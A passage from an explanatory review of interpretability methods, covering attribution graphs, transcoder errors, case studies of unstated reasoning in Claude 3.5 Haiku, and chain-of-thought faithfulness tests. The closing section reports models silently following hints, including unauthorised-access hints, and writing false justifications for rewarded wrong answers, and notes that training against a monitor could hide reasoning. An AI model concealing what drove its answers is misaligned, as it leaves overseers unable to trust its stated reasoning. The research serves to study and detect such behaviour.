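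Newer results on open models are no better. Draye and colleagues' CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B left roughly 20–30% of the variance unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs with about 1.2 million features on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. It left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for a JumpReLU CLT that used more features per token.

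These averages combine layers with very different errors. When every layer had the same number of active features, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training set the number for each layer lowered the error in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. This is a problem for finding unverbalised reasoning, because the more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers.

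Making a transcoder larger reduces its error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of features active at once cut it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. This is a rough estimate, because they fitted the trend over only a fourfold range of sizes.

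### How much of a graph leads back to the prompt

Two scores measure how much error nodes affect a graph. The first, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone, and the rest starts at error nodes. In the invented Michael Jordan example, the two tokens had a combined influence of 0.82 and the error node had 0.18, so the replacement score would be 0.82.

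The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The "basketball" feature in the example got a fifth of its input from the error node, so its share is 0.80.

Completeness is the more lenient score because errors don't accumulate in it. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.9 for one step but 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for five, because it counts only influence that avoids error nodes at every step. A graph can therefore explain most of the input at each step but trace only about 59% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt.

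| Model and transcoder | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, PLTs | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK CLT | 100 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | – | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The first two rows come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, and CLTs again did better than PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, but PLTs were not dramatically worse. The large gap in replacement scores on the telephone prompt may not be typical.

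CLT graphs also have shorter paths. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Averages over many prompts also show shorter paths with the CLT. However, the model may actually perform some of the steps that the CLT skips.

These scores are for whole graphs, but people read pruned ones. On the acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in papers usually show even fewer nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their diagrams, and they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

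### The case for using neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with thresholded neurons, which are the model's own MLP neurons with weak activations set to zero. The neurons did much worse than CLTs and PLTs on every measure in the study, though research from 2026 makes this ranking less clear.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could still choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents", with most of its neurons set to their average activity. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and they need no error nodes because neurons are the model's own parts. However, verb agreement is an easy test, and this experiment did not compare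 neurons with CLTs.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared per-layer transcoders with sparsified MLPs, in which they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction for the layer's output. The sparsified MLPs matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, despite reconstructing the MLP outputs less accurately. Part of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model predicts.

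They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, these features accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers, and often more. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the responses was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The neuron-like features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. Those other features were also less likely to reappear when the transcoder was retrained from a different random starting point.

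A feature with a sensible label can be partly a product of the training run. But transcoder features capture rare, specific concepts better than neurons do. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best matching unit and checked the passage that activated it most strongly. The passage contained the phrase about 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Their main results are for per-layer transcoders, and they describe their evidence on cross-layer transcoders as preliminary.

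### Whether the copy responds like the original

Perturbation tests are the most direct check on mechanistic faithfulness. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature from the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, in the original model and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence values in the graphs. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which others. A feature's total influence also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, which supports using total influence to prune the graphs.

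The 0.72 probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because each test used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the feature's own layer, and some agreement within that range is automatic.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, for example by altering an early feature, and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, while their size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the rescaling numbers fixed, whereas the original recalculates them after the change.

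Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and noticeably worse on size, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the copy works more like the original. PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction.

The transcoder-based copy may sometimes use a different kind of mechanism from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup tables, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions can predict the right answer on a given prompt, but only one would help explain how the model adds numbers in general.

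### What an intervention can prove

Interventions change the original model, so they are better evidence than any score computed inside the copy. The strength of that evidence depends on what researchers measure afterwards.

Under constrained patching, suppressing one feature is nearly guaranteed to weaken the next feature along an edge, as with the Jordan and basketball features. This would happen even if the original model used neither feature.

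A change in features further downstream is more informative because the original model's own later layers have to produce it, but researchers still use the CLT's encoder to measure those features. A change in the probability of the answer is the strongest evidence because that probability is the model's actual behaviour.

The addition prompt "calc: 36+59=" provides a demanding output test. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. This fits a graph in which separate routes handle the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate routes are well supported, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens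 when one of them fails.

Most published interventions test the graph less strictly. Researchers change a whole supernode at once, often over whichever range of layers gives the largest effect, and check only whether the results go up or down. The graph makes far more detailed predictions about the effect of any one feature on any other at any layer, and these tests don't check most of them.

If researchers suppress a feature and the model's answer stays the same, the feature may still normally matter, because other parts of the model may have compensated. If the answer changes, this shows that the step the feature represents can affect the output, but the model may also have had another way to reach the original answer.

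### Why the model attended where it did

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they cannot show why the model attended where it did, and on some prompts that reason is the whole explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not show how the model picked out that word.

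The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 is option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step of interest.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with query-key attribution. An attention head first computes a score for each pair of positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. The score is

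r_q · W_QK · r_k

where r_q and r_k are the residual vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. If each residual vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

Σ_i Σ_j f_i · f_j · (d_i · W_QK · d_j) + bias and error terms

Here i indexes the features at the query position and j those at the key position, f is a feature's activity, and d is its decoder vector. Researchers can sort the pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend to the key position. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

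On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by matching first names with preceding titles like "Aunt" or "Mr." Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of where the important heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

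Getting this effect required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all the other heads cut that number by more than half. This suggests that other heads normally compensate for the intervention, which is the difficulty with failed interventions described above.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. But they could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

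Query-key attribution also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others did so if it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. With attention frozen, the graphs for the yellow and red versions of the question had mostly generic inputs from "banana", and nothing in them explained the different answers.

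The number of possible chains of attention heads between two distant features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of CLTs, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. Effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an edge may be accurate only very close to the prompt studied. The method also explains the score for one position at a time, although the attention a position receives depends on the other positions' scores too. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered its score for another word, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

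*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, training the model further so that it uses less attention. In the retrained GPT-2, explaining 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the graphs are simpler because the model is different, so they may not show how the original GPT-2 reached its answers.

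### When error nodes hide the explanation

Researchers can follow paths that avoid the error nodes on many prompts, but sometimes these nodes cover the part of the graph they need. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with the letters and capitals scrambled, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

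This is probably because scrambled text differs from most of the CLT's training data. It is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. Lindsey and colleagues also report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

Error nodes matter in other methods too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream, which nobody had interpreted, severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough for people to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that on their own they recovered about a fifth of the model's performance on the task, measured from a baseline with everything ablated.

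Attempts to shrink the error nodes have had mixed results. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. This reduced the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs explained no more than before. Draye and colleagues trained for the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

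### Features that stay off

A graph contains only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on features it suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found this when studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people and questions. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The graph for that answer omits these features and the inhibitory edges leading to them.

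To find relevant inactive features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts. They replaced Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the two prompts. This revealed the "can't answer" features, which are active for Batkin but not for Jordan. Researchers can then add these features to the Jordan graph as extra targets and see which inputs kept them below their thresholds.

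To choose the second prompt, however, researchers need some idea of what the model might have done instead. This is manageable for a question about a famous person, but much harder when they are looking for a hidden consideration that nobody has thought of. Part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they don't require a hypothesis in advance.

Looking at the transcoder's weights across many prompts doesn't easily solve this. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Researchers usually filter these out by keeping only pairs of features that are often active at the same time. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will almost never be active alongside it, so the filter removes that connection too. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching instead for inactive features that ablating a single active feature would switch on.

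## Case studies of unstated intermediate steps

Even with these gaps, researchers can follow some attribution graphs from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the method to study ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three of the studies concern steps that the output doesn't show: the recall of one fact to reach another, the choice of a rhyme before writing a line, and the partial results of a sum. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

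### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then identify the capital of Texas as Austin, or it could have memorised the ending from similar sentences in its training text.

The graph contains evidence of both. Its main paths are:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features.
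- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features also support the output "Austin" directly.
- "Dallas" features have direct positive edges to "Austin" features that bypass Texas.

Texas is the unverbalised step, since the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The direct edges from Dallas look like a memorised association between two cities that often appear in the same texts, but they may partly be a product of the CLT, which can skip steps that the original model performs.

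The labels also simplify what is in each group. One "Texas" feature responds to text about law and government in Texas, a topic that hardly matters for this question. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". A fifth is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and a sixth responds to words for "capital" in several languages.

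The researchers then suppressed each group in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

The drop in "Texas" is close to automatic under constrained patching, so it adds little evidence. The output is more informative, since the model still named a state capital with "Dallas" suppressed, although it was the wrong one. This fits a graph in which one route determines the kind of answer and another determines the state, much like the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" routes to "basketball".

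The best-known experiment replaces the intermediate step instead of only weakening it. The researchers first made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and it had the same structure, with "California" features leading to "say Sacramento". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

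The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", and the researchers had not changed the "Dallas" features, so the direct route to "Austin" was available, but the California signal overrode it. Swapping in features for other places also changed the answer to match, though features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be injected more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit that is processing a US state.

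### Other evidence on silent recall

Researchers tested this kind of recall before attribution graphs existed. They call each lookup a hop and the item linking two hops, such as Texas, the bridge entity. A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model made both hops, because it may have seen the combined fact in training.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each hop inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

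The test of the first hop converts the residual stream vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to token scores, as the model does after its last layer. It then compares the score for the start of Stevie Wonder's name with the score when the prompt mentions a different song. At the best layer, the correct song gave the higher score for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one, where chance would give 50%.

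To test the second hop, they nudged the same vector in the direction that raises the score for Stevie Wonder. If the model uses this information, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. Both signs appeared in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

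The results behind these averages varied by question type. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types met a much stricter threshold, with both signs present in more than 64% of prompts. Results were strong in all three model sizes for questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president. Yang and colleagues note that they tested one layer at a time and may have missed other routes to the answer, so the true rates could be higher.

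Their prompts used real facts, which leaves open how much the models had memorised. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people. For example, a model learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse was born.

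The training data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, it also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the low accuracy on its own. A forward pass can only use Hay to look up Showing if the layers that store Russ's marriage come before those that store Hay's birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Training the two kinds of fact into the correct layers didn't help. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally didn't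 help either, because the model did not learn to do this for new questions.

The models did better under easier conditions. Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it had to say who created that person's favourite language or when the language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered correctly about 20% of the time without a chain of thought. When asked directly for the real facts, it was correct about 65% of the time.

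Twenty per cent is low, but no training text connected the fictional person to Scala's creator, so memorisation can't explain the result. It is better evidence than the Dallas study provides that a model can combine two facts without stating the intermediate step. The attribution graph adds a view of what happens inside the model, which this result doesn't provide.

Later studies have largely explained why two invented facts were so hard to combine. Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns one representation of Hay as an answer to give and another as a person to look up facts about. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that in the cases that failed, the lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn such representations into outputs instead of using them for further reasoning.

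*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second hop needs an entity. When facts were stored in the form the model reads, it combined them more often than facts it had already learned. The earlier failures are therefore poor evidence of a limit on what a forward pass can do.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that shortcut-like memorisation is widespread in modern language models, even without explicit training on combined questions. These results would lead one to expect something like the Dallas graph, which has both a route through Texas and a direct route.

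### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the second study, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In rhyming poetry, the last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense. A model that writes one token at a time could leave both problems until it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write a line that leads up to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team expected the model to wait until the end of the line, and had set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

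The graph for "rabbit" suggested instead that Haiku planned the rhyme before writing the second line. Many of the graph's important features were active on the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these candidates in turn supported "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

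This unverbalised reasoning spans several tokens. The model computes the candidates in the forward pass at the newline, and attention makes them available to the later passes that generate the line.

Changing these features changed the last word of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the rhyme feature instead produced a line ending in "jaguar", which suits a hungry animal but doesn't rhyme. Adding a "green" feature, which the researchers had found in another poem, produced a sensible line ending in "green".

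A strong enough "green" signal might make that word more likely wherever the researchers added it, even if the model were not planning. To check, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token after another. The intervention affected the final word only when applied at the newline, the only place where the planning features had been active.

If the model is planning, the chosen rhyme should also affect the words that come before it. To test this, the researchers made a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features on the newline helped activate features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that could lead to "habit". They also let Haiku rewrite the whole line after each intervention, 500 times per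 experiment, and it restructured the line to reach the new ending.

The feature's effect on the word "like" is the most convincing part of the study. If the feature only made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line, we would not expect it to affect a word three words earlier.

To test how general the effect was, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the matching word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". One line they present as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

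The 70% figure measures how often the researchers could impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one without intervention. They report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned an ending, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs can't distinguish between these two cases.

"Planning" here means only that Haiku had at least two candidates for one word, and that the preferred candidate influenced a line of seven words. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model probably can't represent a more complex plan as a fixed set of features, one for each option, and they leave open how it would represent one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for similar behaviour in open models of different sizes.

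### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and it gets all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in the graph that each compute partial information about the sum. They found neither memorised answers nor the method taught in school, though a model could in principle use either.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. A second path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. Together the paths are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number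 to 92 that ends in 5.

Features like "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act as entries in a lookup table. The model has one for each combination, rather than one for each possible sum, because a feature cannot compute a sum in one step from features for the two numbers.

To see why, consider the feature's preactivation at the "=" sign. With attention patterns fixed, the two numbers contribute separately, so it has the form

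h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + k

where u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) that of the second, and k a constant. Suppose the feature is meant to be active when the sum is 5, so it has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2k. If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold θ, their total is above 2θ, so at least one term on the right must also be above θ. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

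Each lookup feature avoids the constraint by responding to only one combination. In an invented example, a first number ending in 6 contributes 1 to the feature, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and everything else contributes 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A feature for sums ending in 5 in a later layer can then add up the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other combinations that give a 5. The weights of Haiku's CLT contain connections of this kind.

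The constraint applies to the model's own neurons as well as to CLT features, so the model also needs an intermediate step, though not necessarily a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues think their lookup tables partly agree with the account based on trigonometry along a helix, because a calculation that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit and slower cycles give the approximate size. Some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the trigonometric account.

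The interventions support the separation between the paths:

| Suppressed features | Effect on the rest of the graph or the answer |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact; answer 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact; answer 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size path suppressed, last-digit path unaffected |
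| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | Answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

The last digit of 98 matches that of 9 + 9, but the same logic doesn't explain the 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into this kind of numerology. The match may be a coincidence, since nothing in the graph implies that a missing 6 should act like a 9. The graph does predict that the first digit will stay correct, as it did in both cases.

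A clearer test comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998, this time with the last digit that the lookup table implies.

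The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements. One observation had started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. None of these texts mentions addition, so the model first has to work out that it needs to add, and which numbers. The researchers have not explained how it does this.

Partial results can also feed into a longer calculation. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 without writing the 9. In the graph, features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also activate features for the multiplication when other features indicate that the expression continues. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one, but the graph for that sum contains no such step.

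### How typical the cases are

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this share is hard to quantify precisely. They also judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The published case studies come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

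The researchers describe the studies as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. One couplet is enough to show that Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does so. Adding more couplets selected in the same way wouldn't help much in estimating that frequency.

The selection also favours mechanisms that the method handles well and chains short enough for a person to follow. A collection of successful graphs therefore makes a model's reasoning look tidier than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms are, even on simple prompts.

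Researchers might also find only what they are looking for, especially since they group the features by hand and did not register their hypotheses in advance. The couplet is reassuring because the result contradicted what they expected. They also say they tried to run the validating interventions only after choosing which cases to study, which should have kept them from picking cases because the interventions worked.

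Labour limits how many prompts anyone can examine this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and get an overall picture in one to two hours, but that validation takes longer. These times are for cases where the method works, on prompts only tens of words long.

The unsuccessful three quarters of attempts matter more for safety. The low success rate doesn't weaken the finding when a graph reveals a worrying step and an intervention confirms it, but a graph without such a step is much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

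### Whether the model normally uses the step

By itself, the Sacramento swap shows only that later layers will turn a strong California signal into the capital of California when the prompt asks for a capital. Anthropic takes the result to mean that Haiku uses the intermediate step to determine its answer, but on the original prompt, the direct route from Dallas might have been enough to produce "Austin", with the Texas route adding little.

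The strength of the interventions makes this harder to settle. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to, in order to change an answer, add a feature at well above its typical activity and set suppressed features below zero. Setting a "Texas" feature below zero pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing the feature's effect. The model may never be in such a state on ordinary text, so its response could differ from how it normally works.

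The test by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the effect of a vanishingly small change. Their result for the second hop was also much weaker, at around 60% where chance is 50%. The comparison isn't direct, because they used older models and a cruder way of identifying the bridge entity. But their result is a reason not to assume that a dramatic effect from a swap reflects an equally large role in normal use.

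The evidence that the model normally uses the Texas step comes from the graph and the swap together. The "Texas" features were active without any intervention, and the graph gives them a positive effect on "Austin" at that natural level of activity. The swap confirmed in the original model that the later layers respond to which state is represented. It would be odd if the model computed Texas and could turn a state into its capital, but used neither. The Texas step therefore probably contributes to the answer, but nobody has shown how much the answer depends on it.

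Measuring that share would take a more balanced experiment. Researchers could set the "Texas" features to zero while leaving the direct route from Dallas intact, then block the direct route while leaving the "Texas" features intact, and record how far the probability of "Austin" falls each time. This would probably still underestimate the contribution of both routes, because CLT features capture mechanisms incompletely.

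One of the couplet experiments provides better evidence of normal use. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" without supplying a replacement, Haiku wrote "habit", which the graph had already shown as the other candidate on the newline. Adding "green" shows only that Haiku will write towards an ending that someone imposes on it.

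## Cases where the stated reasoning and the internal computation differ

Haiku completed the Dallas prompt without explaining its answer, so omitting Texas did not misrepresent its reasoning. A chain of thought is different because people read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers don't need to look inside the model to show that such an account is incomplete.

### Testing with hints

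Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model picks D without the hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They usually report how often it does, as a percentage of the answers that a hint changed.

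Anthropic ran this test in April 2025 on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others gave the model the answer along with a statement that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, and left it to decide whether to use the answer. Across all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised-access one, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

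The chains of thought that omitted the hints were on average much longer than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Training Claude to rely more on its chain of thought for hard maths and coding problems made it mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead.

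Those figures are out of date, and newer models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind. The share of changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for consistency hints, where the conversation includes an earlier reply from the model giving the hinted answer.

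The rates also depend on how researchers classify responses. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers was barely better than chance in one comparison. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect little more than a difference in classification method.

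Whether a model mentions a hint depends more clearly on how hard the hint is to use. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models followed hints silently mainly when doing so took no work. In a 2026 replication, Arav Dhoot tested this on 11 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gives the answer outright. A complex one might give it as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and the answer letters are numbered from A = 0. The sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

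All 11 models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used a hint worked through the calculation in their text. The GPT-5.5 figure may be too high because OpenAI shows only a summary of that model's reasoning, which may have left out a hint that the full text mentioned.

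This fits the argument that models have to write down steps that are too hard for their forward passes. But Dhoot also measured which complex hints each model could decode without writing anything, and even for those, judges found that the model used the hint without mentioning it in fewer than 30% of cases. Models often write out steps they could have done without writing them down. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

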